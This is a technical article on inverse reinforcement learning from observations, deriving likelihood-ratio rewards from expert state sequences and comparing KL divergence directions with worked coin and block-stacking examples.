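# Inverse reinforcement learning from observations: rewards derived from the likelihood of expert state sequences

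## Learning a task by watching, without seeing the actions

In inverse reinforcement learning from observations, a machine learns a task from recordings that show what happened but not the commands that caused it. The recordings come from an *expert*, a person or machine that already performs the task. The learner, or *imitator*, uses them to construct a reward, a numerical score for behaviour, and then practises until its own behaviour scores well. One way to build the reward is to fit a probability model to the recordings and reward the imitator for sequences of events that are probable under that model.

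Learning without seeing the actions is attractive mostly because video of people and machines doing useful things is plentiful, and hardly any of it comes with a log of muscle activations or motor currents. Suppose a robot arm has to learn to stack blocks using only a hundred videos of another arm doing so. The videos show joints turning and blocks moving, but nobody recorded the commands sent to that arm's motors.

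### States, actions and rewards

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a *state* as a minimal set of variables that, together with future commands, determines how a system will evolve. For the arm and its table, the state consists of the joint angles and speeds plus the position and motion of every block. An *observation* is what the sensors measure, here a camera frame. It can omit part of the state, since a single frame doesn't show speeds or a block hidden behind the gripper. Much of the theory nevertheless treats the observation as the state.

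An *action* is a command the arm sends to its motors. Its *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The *environment dynamics*, T(s′|s,a), give the probability of each next state s′ once the arm has acted, and they are deterministic if every action in every state has exactly one possible outcome. One attempt at the task is an *episode*, and the states and actions along it form a *trajectory*, τ. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write its probability as a product over time steps t, starting from the probability of the first state:

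p(τ) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

Each step contributes two factors to a trajectory's probability, π(a|s) for the arm's choice of action and T(s′|s,a) for the physics. Film records only the states, or pictures of them, so the probability of seeing s′ after s is the sum of π(a|s) T(s′|s,a) over all the actions that could have led there. This sum combines the arm's choice with the physics. An *observation sequence*, X, is the ordered states or frames of one episode, without the actions. The expert's behaviour produces a probability distribution over such sequences, p_D (D for demonstrator), and the imitator's behaviour produces another, p_I.

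A *reward* assigns a number to each step, such as 1 when one block rests on another and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected return.

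Reinforcement learning works very well when the reward is obvious. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs surpassed the best human players by playing against themselves. The reward for stacking is less obvious, since an arm rewarded for the height of the red block may simply hold the block in the air. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then turn that reward into a policy.

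### What to do when the actions are missing

*Behavioural cloning*, the simplest way to learn from an expert, needs no reward. It treats imitation as supervised learning, fitting a policy that predicts the expert's action (the label) from the state (the input). It cannot be used on a hundred films of stacking, because they supply states but no actions, which leaves the learner with no error to minimise.

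Even with action labels, cloning is known to suffer from compounding errors. An arm that grips a block a few millimetres off centre ends up in a state the expert never visited, where its next prediction is worse. Gammelli and colleagues describe a remedy called DAgger, which lets the learner act and then has the expert supply the right action for each state the learner reached, so it also requires expert actions.

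The imitator can guess the missing actions. It first moves its own arm about and records each state, action and next state. It uses these records to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which predicts the action between two successive states. The model then labels the films with actions, and cloning can go ahead. The labels are good only if each transition identifies its action and the filmed arm responds to commands roughly as the imitator's does. The first condition can fail when a gripper squeezes a block twice as hard, for example, because the film may look exactly the same.

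Learning a reward avoids the need to know the expert's actions. A reward that scores observations can rate any film, including one of the imitator's own attempts. The imitator knows its own actions, so it can try a motion, check the score and adjust. The two arms need not have the same motors. However, the imitator may need a great deal of practice, which on a real arm takes time and sometimes damages hardware. The reward must also give sensible scores in the odd states that a beginner gets into and the expert films never show.

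### Log-likelihood, entropy and KL divergence

The imitator needs a measure of fit to judge whether a sequence looks like the expert's. A single choice illustrates the three main quantities involved. Suppose the expert starts each tower with either the red block or the blue one, and picks red 80% of the time.

The *log-likelihood* of a film under a model is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log-likelihoods of independent films add up, as do those of successive steps within one film. Suppose four films have a red start and one has a blue start. Under a model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and blue 0.2, their log-likelihood is 4 × ln 0.8 + ln 0.2 ≈ −2.50. Under a 50:50 model, it is 5 × ln 0.5 ≈ −3.47. The first model fits the films better because its log-likelihood is higher.

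*Entropy* measures how unpredictable a distribution is. It is the average of −log p over outcomes drawn from p itself. The entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50 for the 80:20 expert, 0.69 for a 50:50 expert, which is the maximum for two outcomes, and zero for an expert who always starts with red. Entropy also limits how well a model can predict the expert. Even a perfect model of the 80:20 expert averages a log-likelihood of −0.50 per film, which is the −2.50 above divided by five.

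The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* is the loss from using the wrong model. KL(p‖q) is the average of log p − log q over outcomes drawn from p. With the 80:20 expert as p and the 50:50 model as q, it comes to 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19, the gap between 0.69 and 0.50. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q agree. It is no ordinary distance, though, because swapping p and q changes the answer, sometimes drastically:

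| Expert (red:blue) | Imitator (red:blue) | KL(p_D‖p_I) | KL(p_I‖p_D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80:20 | 50:50 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 50:50 | 99:1 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 50:50 | 100:0 | infinite | 0.69 |
| 100:0 | 50:50 | 0.69 | infinite |

KL(p_D‖p_I) averages over what the expert does, so it penalizes an imitator for leaving out expert behavior. If the expert starts with blue half the time and the imitator never does, the divergence is infinite. KL(p_I‖p_D) averages over what the imitator does, so it penalizes behavior the expert avoids. Leaving out blue now gives a divergence of only 0.69, but starting with blue when the expert never would makes it infinite. An imitator trained on the first measure tends to cover everything the expert does, but may also do things the expert avoids. One trained on the second does only things the expert does, but may learn only some of them.

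As formulated in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), behavioural cloning minimises the first kind of divergence between the expert's and the learner's choice of action, averaged over the states in the data. The second kind leads to the likelihood-ratio reward, log p_D minus log p_I.

### From Ng and Russell to imitation without actions

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. There are many such rewards, always including the useless one that is zero everywhere.

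Four years later, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to imitate an expert well without identifying the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for the arm might be the number of stacked blocks, the height of the tower and the number of collisions. The expected return is then the same weighted sum of the expected feature totals, so an imitator that matches the expert's totals also matches the expert's expected return, whatever the weights are. A near match is enough, because if the weight vector has length at most 1 and the feature totals differ by at most ε, the returns differ by at most ε.

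The algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy on those weights. It stops once the margin is negligible. The performance guarantee depends entirely on the feature list. If the expert cares about something that is not on the list, such as setting blocks down gently, the learned policy may not do it, even if it matches the expert on every listed feature.

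Many different behaviours can also produce the same feature totals, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for choosing among them. Of all the distributions over trajectories that match the expert's features, take the one with the highest entropy, since it adds no preference beyond what the features require. The result is the core assumption of *maximum-entropy IRL*, that a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward R(τ):

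p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by about 2.72. If the arm had only two possible trajectories, and the expert chose red-first four times as often as blue-first, the return for red-first would have to be ln 4, or about 1.39, higher. Taking logarithms gives log p(τ) = R(τ) − log Z. Under this assumption, a trajectory's log-likelihood equals its return up to a constant, which makes likelihood a candidate for a reward.

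Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. For trips the model had not seen, its most likely route between the start and destination shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 75.3% for maximum margin planning, an earlier IRL method, and 72.4% for simply predicting the fastest route. The GPS data recorded where each cab was but not how it was steered, which was enough because each turn can be inferred from the next stretch of road. Route choice is still a prominent application of IRL. The largest published real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 model for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and data from 110 million trips.

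The exponential formula is exact only when the dynamics are deterministic. A road network comes close to this, but blocks that slip and topple may not. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the formula by the transition probabilities and described the result as an approximation that is good when randomness has little effect on behaviour.

Gleave and Toyer show how the approximation in maximum entropy IRL can fail. In their example, an agent can take a long, safe route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a reward of −100. The approximation treats the agent as able to choose the lucky outcome, with only a small penalty of log 2. If later rewards are discounted enough, it predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, although the safe route has the higher expected return. A later version, *maximum causal entropy* IRL,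 avoids this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

Generative adversarial imitation learning, introduced in 2016, replaced the feature list with a trained classifier. Murphy presents it as one of a family of methods that match distributions directly. If the imitator visits the same state-action pairs as the expert, equally often, it must earn a similar return, because the reward depends only on those pairs. The classifier, or *discriminator*, and the imitator train in alternation. The discriminator learns to tell the expert's pairs from the imitator's, while the imitator learns to produce pairs that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's.

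This discriminator still needed the expert's actions. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018), Faraz Torabi, Garrett Warnell and Peter Stone gave it pairs of successive states instead, so the imitator could learn from videos alone. Engineers have to keep retraining the discriminator as the imitator improves, whereas they can fit a probability model to the expert's videos once, before the imitator starts training.

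## From matching observation sequences to a reward

One way to get a reward from a model of the expert's observation sequences is to predict the next observation and reward the imitator when the real one is close to the prediction. Kimura, Tachibana and colleagues (2018), in *Internal Model from Observations for Reward Shaping*, tried this on four tasks: a two-joint arm reaching for a target, a point steering around an obstacle, and the video games Flappy Bird and Super Mario Bros. If prediction errors are Gaussian, the squared error equals the negative log-likelihood up to a scale and a constant, so their reward is a reshaped form of the *likelihood reward*, log p_D of the next observation given the earlier ones.

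Rewards based on the likelihood of expert state sequences often worked. In Flappy Bird, the agent learned faster with rewards from a model trained on ten expert episodes than with the game's own points. But in Super Mario Bros., where the model was trained on 15 videos of five players, the agent could earn reward by standing still at the start of the level, because no enemies appear until Mario moves and an unchanging screen is easy to predict. Kimura and colleagues added a threshold, set from the reward for standing still, and gave no reward for frames that fell below it.

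The likelihood reward was justified by the hypothesis that experts choose actions that bring high reward, so an agent whose states resemble an expert's should earn high reward too. Three years later, a derivation from an explicit objective produced the same reward minus a second term, which removes the reward an agent could gain merely by being predictable.

### The derivation

In *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021) started from the goal of bringing the imitator's distribution, p_I, as close as possible to the expert's, p_D. They called the resulting method FORM (Future Observation Reward Model).

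Begin with whole trajectories, actions included. If both arms obey the same physics and start from the same distribution of states, those factors cancel when one probability is divided by the other, and only the policies remain:

KL(p_I(τ)‖p_D(τ)) = E_I[ Σₜ log π_I(aₜ|xₜ) − log π_D(aₜ|xₜ) ]

Here x is an observation and E_I is an average over the imitator's own episodes. The formula is no use with film, because it contains π_D, the probability of expert actions that nobody recorded. So the next step is to add up the probabilities of all the action sequences A that could have produced a given observation sequence X (for continuous actions, the sum is an integral):

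p_I(X) = Σ_A p_I(X, A), and likewise for p_D(X)

The goal is now to minimise KL(p_I(X)‖p_D(X)). This is never larger than the divergence over trajectories, since adding up over actions can hide a difference between two behaviours but cannot create one. The physics no longer cancels, though, because each sum blends it with a different policy. Flipping the sign gives a quantity to maximise:

E_I[ log p_D(X) − log p_I(X) ]

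This is one number for a whole episode. The chain rule of probability splits it into steps:

log p(X) = log p(x₀) + Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁)

The policy has no influence on the first observation, x₀, so its terms add a constant that training cannot change, and they drop out. What remains is a sum with one term per step, which is exactly the form of a return. Each term is the *likelihood-ratio reward*:

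rₜ = log p_D(xₜ | earlier observations) − log p_I(xₜ | earlier observations)

If the expert starts with the red block 80% of the time and the imitator still chooses 50:50, a red start gets a reward of ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 and a blue start gets ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92. The imitator's average reward is −0.22, the negative of the divergence. Once the imitator also chooses red 80% of the time, both rewards are zero.

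Computing the reward requires two *effect models*, which predict the next observation from earlier ones without taking the action as an input. The dynamics models common in reinforcement learning do take the action as an input, and they describe only the physics. The expert's effect model stays fixed during practice, but the imitator's, or *self-model*, has to keep learning from the imitator's latest attempts.

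### Why the imitator can treat the reward as fixed

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the reward stays fixed while the policy changes. The likelihood-ratio reward contains p_I, so it changes with every update. Jaegle and colleagues proved that this does not affect the gradient.

Let θ stand for the parameters of the policy, and write ρ(X) for log p_D(X) − log p_I(X). The expected return is J = Σ_X p_I(X) ρ(X), and the product rule gives its gradient two parts:

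∇J = Σ_X ρ(X) ∇p_I(X) + Σ_X p_I(X) ∇ρ(X)

The part containing ∇ρ is the one that a standard algorithm ignores. Since p_D does not depend on θ, ∇ρ is just −∇log p_I. And since ∇log p_I = ∇p_I / p_I, the ignored part is zero:

−Σ_X p_I(X) ∇log p_I(X) = −Σ_X ∇p_I(X) = −∇ Σ_X p_I(X) = −∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all sequences sum to one, so raising the probability of some lowers the total probability of the rest by the same amount. If the imitator starts with red with probability q and otherwise with blue, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to q is 1/q for red and −1/(1−q) for blue. Multiplying each derivative by the probability of its color gives 1 and −1, which sum to zero.

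In the part that remains, only the policy's factors in a trajectory's probability depend on θ, so ∇p_I(τ) = p_I(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|xₜ). Therefore:

∇J = E_I[ ρ(X) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|xₜ) ]

This is the standard policy gradient for a fixed reward. The imitator runs an episode, adds up the rewards, and makes the actions it took more likely in proportion to the total.

In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) report that code for training language models often estimates the KL divergence from samples and then differentiates the estimate. For the plain log-ratio, this mistake yields only the vanishing term, which averages zero, so each update is noise. In their small test, the divergence rose instead of falling. They also warn against crediting each choice only with the log-ratio at its own step. A crooked grip at step 5 spoils the frames at step 50, so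 the update at step 5 needs the sum of all rewards from that step on. Reinforcement learning uses this sum but usually discounts later rewards, which the derivation does not do. Jaegle and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99.

*On-policy distillation* now uses the same reward to train language models. A student model writes text, and a teacher model scores each token (a word or piece of a word). *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) expresses the reward for a token as its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student, and *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) proves again that the extra gradient term is zero. The student's action is the token that appears in the text, so the student can compute log p_I exactly, whereas a robot arm has to estimate it with a self-model.

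### Large steps, stale self-models and old data

The proof covers only the gradient at the current policy, not what happens if the imitator keeps maximising the same reward for long. At 50:50, red earned 0.47 and blue −0.92. An imitator that fully maximised this reward would always choose red, and its divergence from the expert would be ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22, exactly the same as at 50:50.

Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, identified this problem for log-ratio rewards in general, which reduce the divergence only if each policy update is small enough. To fix it, they subtract a penalty for departing from the previous policy. They prove that any policy that scores better on the penalised objective also has a lower KL(p_I‖p_D), whatever the step size, provided the estimated ratio is accurate. In the red-and-blue example,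 a single step reaches the penalised optimum of 80:20.

Arenz and Neumann also point out that a reward depending on the current policy does not solve the inverse reinforcement learning problem. Once the imitator matches the expert, this reward is zero for everything the expert does, so a new learner could not infer the task from it.

*Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) does let the policy converge under a fixed reward. It imitates from states alone, using a reward based on optimal transport, which measures how much probability mass must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. This reward also changes with the policy, so the algorithm re-estimates it each time the policy converges, then resumes training.

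A self-model that lags behind the imitator distorts the reward in a predictable way. If m is the self-model's distribution, the average return becomes:

E_I[ log p_D(X) − log m(X) ] = −KL(p_I‖p_D) + KL(p_I‖m)

The additional term is never negative, so an inaccurate self-model always makes the imitator seem to do better than it does, and the term rewards the imitator for differing from its recent past. Suppose the imitator has reached 80:20 but its self-model is still at 70:30. The rewards for red and blue should both be zero, but red gets 0.13 and blue gets −0.41, so training continues past the target. A small lag does little harm because KL(p_I‖m) is flat near the point where p_I and m are equal.

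The identity also qualifies Jaegle and colleagues' claim that FORM is not adversarial because its objective is a divergence and not a contest. This is true of the objective, but during training, fitting the self-model lowers the estimated return while improving the policy raises it, so the two steps oppose each other.

Many algorithms save practice time by keeping past episodes in a replay buffer and learning from them repeatedly, but the gradient and the self-model both require episodes from the current policy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) gives the exact correction, which weights each old sequence by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For a robot arm, this weight is the product of the probability ratios for all the actions in the episode. If the new policy makes each of 100 actions just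 5% more likely, the weight is about 130, so a few episodes can dominate the average. Jaegle and colleagues expected training to be easiest on fresh data, but found it stable with a replay buffer when they recomputed rewards for each batch as they drew it and partly corrected for the change in policy.

Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation by State-Only Distribution Matching*, avoided the self-model altogether. By Bayes' theorem, for any action a that could have led from x to x′:

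p_I(x′|x) = T(x′|x,a) π(a|x) / p_I(a|x,x′)

The imitator knows its own policy π. It can learn the dynamics T from data of any age, because they do not change with the policy. Only the inverse dynamics model, p_I(a|x,x′), needs updating as the policy changes. If T is exact, errors in the inverse model can only make the estimated divergence too high, so fitting that model and improving the policy both lower the estimate. Boborzi and colleagues argue that this holds even with a buffer that mixes old and new episodes, assuming ample data and well-fitted models.

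They also noticed that −log p_I already rewards variety, so an algorithm with its own bonus for random actions rewards variety twice. They link this to FORM's weaker results in their tests with one or two expert episodes, though their method differs from FORM in other ways.

### What the derivation assumes

Both effect models have to be accurate on the imitator's sequences, but the expert's model was not trained on any of them. Where p_D is zero and p_I is not, the true divergence is infinite, as *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) notes for language models. Learned densities seldom reach exactly zero, but their logarithms can become so negative that one odd frame dominates an episode's reward. Boborzi and colleagues cut off each log-probability at −15. A good fit to the films also doesn't guarantee a good reward. Jaegle and colleagues found that the expert model's training likelihood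 poorly predicted the imitator's performance, so they had to train the imitator to find out how well it would do. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* reports a similar problem in distillation, where the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable the further a student gets into its own text.

The expert and the imitator should also have the same distribution of first observations. The policy cannot affect x₀, so dropping it leaves the gradient correct even if the two distributions differ. But if the films always begin with a row of blocks and the imitator always begins with a heap, an exact match is impossible, and the expert's model has to extrapolate from the first frame.

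The chain rule conditions each observation on *all* the earlier ones. A model that conditions only on the latest one is exact only if the observations are *Markov*, meaning that once the latest observation is known, earlier ones don't help predict the future. Suppose the films show an arm sweeping steadily from side to side, and each frame shows the arm's position but not its direction. In the middle of the sweep, a one-step model gives left and right equal probability, so an imitator that jitters there scores as well as one that sweeps. Conditioning on the last two frames gives the model the arm's direction.

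Jaegle and colleagues used one-step models on simulated robots whose observations included velocities, but their derivation works equally well with longer histories. Velocities do not help if the expert relies on memory. For example, if the expert inspects every block once before stacking any, no single observation shows which blocks it has already inspected.

### The opposite direction: making the expert's films likely

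Swapping the two distributions gives a different method:

KL(p_D‖p_I) = E_D[ log p_D(X) ] − E_D[ log p_I(X) ]

Here E_D averages over the expert's sequences. Because E_D[log p_D(X)] does not depend on the imitator, minimising the divergence means maximising the log-likelihood of the expert's sequences under the imitator's distribution. This needs no density model of the expert, because the average can be estimated directly from the expert's sequences. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) makes this point about demonstrations that include actions, for which the method amounts to supervised learning. It describes imitation by minimising the reverse divergence, KL(p_I‖p_D), as an interesting direction for research.

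Without the expert's actions, the imitator must calculate how likely it would have been to produce each transition by summing π(a|x) T(x′|x,a) over its possible actions, which requires a dynamics model, T. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning non-Markovian Decision-Making from State-only Sequences*, treat the expert's actions as *latent variables*, which shaped the data but do not appear in it. For each transition in the films, the imitator samples several actions from its policy. The dynamics model gives the probability that each would have led to the next state in the film, and the policy then shifts towards the actions with the highest probabilities. If the imitator samples a gentle and a firm push equally often, and these have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 of producing the recorded movement, the firm push gets three times the weight. If two actions are equally likely to produce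 the movement, their relative probabilities in the policy stay the same. The imitator also practises from time to time so that its dynamics model continues to match the real environment.

Qin and colleagues then prove that this likelihood maximisation has the same optimal policy as a decision problem with the reward

r = log Σ_a π(a | earlier states) T(x′|x,a)

The proof assumes known dynamics and access to the expert's true next-state distribution. It starts from the case in which maximum likelihood reproduces that distribution exactly, so that p_I equals p_D. In this case, the reward equals the likelihood reward.

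Away from the optimum, the theorem's reward is the log-likelihood under the *imitator's* distribution, and the value function averages it over the *expert's* sequences. An agent rewarded with log p_D on its own sequences is solving a different problem, whose objective lacks the −log p_I term. The theorem therefore does not support using the likelihood reward alone.

### Drawing cubic curves

To test how much history a policy needs, Qin and colleagues built a small drawing task. A point moves right by 0.1 at every step, and the action sets how far it moves up or down. The expert's paths are all cubic curves, y = ax³ + bx² + cx + d, with different coefficients. Four consecutive points determine the next one:

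yₜ₊₁ = 4yₜ − 6yₜ₋₁ + 4yₜ₋₂ − yₜ₋₃

A policy that sees only the current point therefore cannot continue the curve, even though the physics of the task is Markov. The experimenters trained policies that saw 1, 2, 4 or 6 points, including the current one. They fitted a cubic to each path the policies drew, counted how many paths had a clear cubic bend, and measured the error of the fit.

With four or six points, most paths passed the test early in training. The six-point policy took longer to train than the four-point policy but ended up just as good. The one-point policy failed completely, drawing curves that were not cubic. The two-point policy drew some cubic-looking paths after long training, which Qin and colleagues tentatively attribute to its ability to represent several possible continuations at once. Behavioural cloning, trained with the true actions, drew only straight lines from one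 or two points.

Even with four points, cloning produced worse curves than the latent-action method. But when both received the expert's own previous points, their next-step errors were both about 0.0004, so the difference in the curves seems to come from compounding errors. The experiment is strong evidence that history matters, but weak evidence about missing actions, because the change in height between two points reveals the action exactly.

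In five simulated control tasks with ten expert episodes each, the states already included the information needed to predict what came next, and longer histories made little difference. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, policies that saw one, two or three states scored 3045, 3054 and 3051.

### What each direction needs

| | KL(p_I‖p_D) | KL(p_D‖p_I) |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over | the imitator's own episodes | the expert's films |
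| Has to estimate | log p_D and log p_I | log p_I only |
| Needs a dynamics model | no, if it has a self-model | yes, if actions are missing |
| Tolerates | expert behaviour that the imitator leaves out | extra behaviour that the expert avoids |
| Most vulnerable to | errors in p_D away from the films | errors in the dynamics, and films the imitator cannot reproduce |

If the filmed arm can reach farther than the imitator's, some films may show movements that the imitator cannot make. A single such film makes maximum likelihood fail, because the film's log-likelihood is minus infinity. Minimizing KL(p_I‖p_D) lets the imitator ignore that film and copy the rest. But if the expert model wrongly gives high probability to a strange posture, this objective will draw the imitator toward it. Maximum likelihood avoids this problem because it doesn't need an estimate of what the expert would do in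 states the films do not show.

If the imitator can match the expert exactly, both divergences have the same solution. Arenz and Neumann note that it often cannot, because many policies choose actions from a single bell curve around a mean. Suppose the expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A single bell curve that makes both routes likely is centred between them, where the obstacle is. An imitator that minimises KL(p_I‖p_D) tends to pick one side, which is less varied but safer.

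The choice also matters when there are several experts and each has a separate model. The ordinary average of the experts' distributions minimizes KL(p_D‖p_I) averaged over the experts. For KL(p_I‖p_D), *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows, for language models with several teachers, that the minimizer is the geometric mean of their probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. If one expert starts with red 99% of the time and another 50%, the ordinary average gives red about 75% and the rescaled geometric mean about 91%. If one expert never starts with blue, the geometric mean also gives blue zero probability. Pooling all the films into one model of p_D removes the difference, because the pooled distribution is already the ordinary average.

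## Why the most likely behaviour is not the expert's behaviour

An imitator that maximises the likelihood reward, log p_D, looks for the single sequence that is most likely under the expert model. Subtracting the self-model's term, log p_I, gives the likelihood-ratio reward, log p_D − log p_I. To maximise this reward, the imitator tries to produce all the expert's sequences, each as often as the expert does.

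The difference becomes visible when the objective is split into two parts:

−KL(p_I‖p_D) = E_I[ log p_D(X) ] + H(p_I), where H(p_I) = −E_I[ log p_I(X) ]

The likelihood part, E_I[log p_D(X)], is the average total likelihood reward per episode. The entropy part, H(p_I), measures how varied the imitator's own sequences are, and a reward without the self-model omits it.

The two aims still get mixed up. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) states its goal as matching the expert's distribution, but formalises this as minimising a cross-entropy, which is the negative of the likelihood term. Its reward increases as the imitator gets closer to its nearest neighbours in the expert data. Taken alone, minimising the cross-entropy favours staying where the expert data are densest.

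### An expert who shows heads 60% of the time

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, explain the problem with a biased coin. Suppose the expert lays down a coin at every step, heads up with probability 0.6, regardless of what came before. The imitator can lay down either face. Showing heads earns a likelihood reward of ln 0.6 ≈ −0.511, and showing tails earns ln 0.4 ≈ −0.916. These are the averages per coin for four imitators:

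| Imitator shows heads | Likelihood part | Entropy part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | −0.511 | 0 | −0.511 |
| 80% | −0.592 | 0.500 | −0.092 |
| 60% | −0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.714 | 0.693 | −0.020 |

Of the four behaviours, always showing heads scores best on likelihood alone, and the expert's own behaviour comes third. If q is the imitator's share of heads, the likelihood part is q ln 0.6 + (1−q) ln 0.4. This is a straight line in q, so its maximum is at one end. Adding the entropy gives a curve with slope ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(q/(1−q)), which is zero only at q = 0.6, the expert's share of heads.

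The best imitator's behaviour also depends on the weight on the entropy. If that weight is α instead of 1, the imitator's odds of heads are (0.6/0.4) raised to the power 1/α. It shows heads 55% of the time at α = 2 and 69% of the time at α = 0.5, and this share approaches 100% as α approaches zero.

If the expert were deterministic, the two aims would coincide, at least in a deterministic environment. *Probability Density Estimation Based Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a similar result for demonstrations that include actions: if the expert is deterministic, the policy that maximises the paper's density-based reward is the expert's own.

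### Typical sequences

In an episode of 1,000 coins, the all-heads sequence has a probability of about 10⁻²²², which is about 10⁷⁰ times the probability of any particular sequence with 600 heads. But the expert will in practice never produce all heads, because only one sequence is all heads, while about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ sequences have exactly 600. About 95% of the expert's episodes contain between 570 and 630 heads.

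In information theory, a sequence is *typical* if its average −log p per step is close to the entropy, here 0.673. In a long episode, nearly all the probability belongs to typical sequences. The all-heads sequence averages 0.511, so it is too probable to be typical. Escontrela and colleagues give a similar example from images. A density model trained on handwritten digits often assigns the highest likelihood to a blank background, although no blank image appears in the training data.

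An imitator can produce a typical sequence and still fail to match the expert. Suppose it repeated the pattern heads, heads, heads, tails, tails for ever. It would show 60% heads, and its one sequence would be typical. But it would have no entropy, so its divergence from the expert would be 0.673 per coin, worse than the 0.511 for always showing heads. The expert's variety lies in the differences between episodes, so an imitator that always produces the same episode cannot reproduce it.

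### Why the imitator may stand still

The expert's average likelihood reward in a given state is the negative entropy of what it does next. The reward therefore favours states where the expert is predictable, whether or not anything useful happens there.

Suppose the filmed arm sometimes rests between movements. From one frame to the next, a resting arm stays at rest with probability 0.9, while a moving arm continues in one of four equally likely ways, each with probability 0.25. An imitator that rests for 100 steps receives a reward of 100 × ln 0.9 ≈ −10.5, while one that keeps moving receives 100 × ln 0.25 ≈ −139. Resting therefore gets a much higher likelihood reward, although an expert that starts at rest would stay there for 100 steps only about once in 38,000 episodes.

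Kimura and colleagues used a threshold to stop Mario from earning reward this way, but the entropy term makes a threshold unnecessary. An imitator that always rests has zero entropy, so it scores −10.5, while one that rests and moves as the expert does scores zero.

### A learned self-model

Of the three common ways to supply the missing entropy, only the self-model of Jaegle and colleagues directly estimates the quantity in the derivation. If the self-model is accurate, the average of −log p_I over the imitator's episodes equals H(p_I), whatever the dynamics. Its weaknesses come from having to estimate p_I.

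A self-model overstates the entropy if it lags behind the imitator or sees too little history. For the imitator that repeats heads, heads, heads, tails, tails, a self-model that only counted faces would give heads a 60% probability on every coin. It would estimate the entropy as 0.673 per coin, which would make the imitator appear to match the expert perfectly. A self-model that saw the previous three coins could predict every coin exactly, and would correctly estimate the entropy as zero.

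Training can also cycle between behaviours. Suppose each episode has just one coin, and the expert shows heads more often than tails. As with the red and blue blocks, an imitator that fully maximises the reward from a 50:50 self-model always shows heads. Once the self-model has learned this, the reward for tails is far higher than for heads, and the imitator switches to always showing tails. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) studies a closely related reward, which compares how often an agent visits each state with a target distribution, and treats the policy and the density model as players in a zero-sum game. In a small grid world, the policy and the density model showed the same kind of cycle, alternating between the left and right halves.

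Their remedy is to fit the density model to the average of all past policies. In the coin game, heads is then the better choice when its past share is below 60%, and tails when that share is above 60%, so the share settles at 60%. The finished agent picks one of its past policies at random for each episode. A replay buffer may have a similar steadying effect, since the self-model is then fitted to a mixture of recent policies.

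### The entropy of the imitator's actions

The imitator has direct access to its own policy, so it can compute the entropy of its actions without a self-model. Standard algorithms such as soft actor-critic already add this entropy to the reward. If the films included the expert's actions, this entropy would often be the right term to add. *Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a proof in which the divergence between trajectories reduces to a reward for the expert's behaviour plus the entropy of the policy. Without the expert's actions, the entropy of the imitator's actions has to substitute for the entropy of its observations.

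Chang, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2022), in *IL-flOw*, set out when it can. Their method rewards the imitator with log p_D of each transition, taken from a density model. They first split the entropy of a sequence into steps, treating each observation as depending only on the one before:

H(p_I) = E_I[ Σₜ H(xₜ₊₁|xₜ) ]

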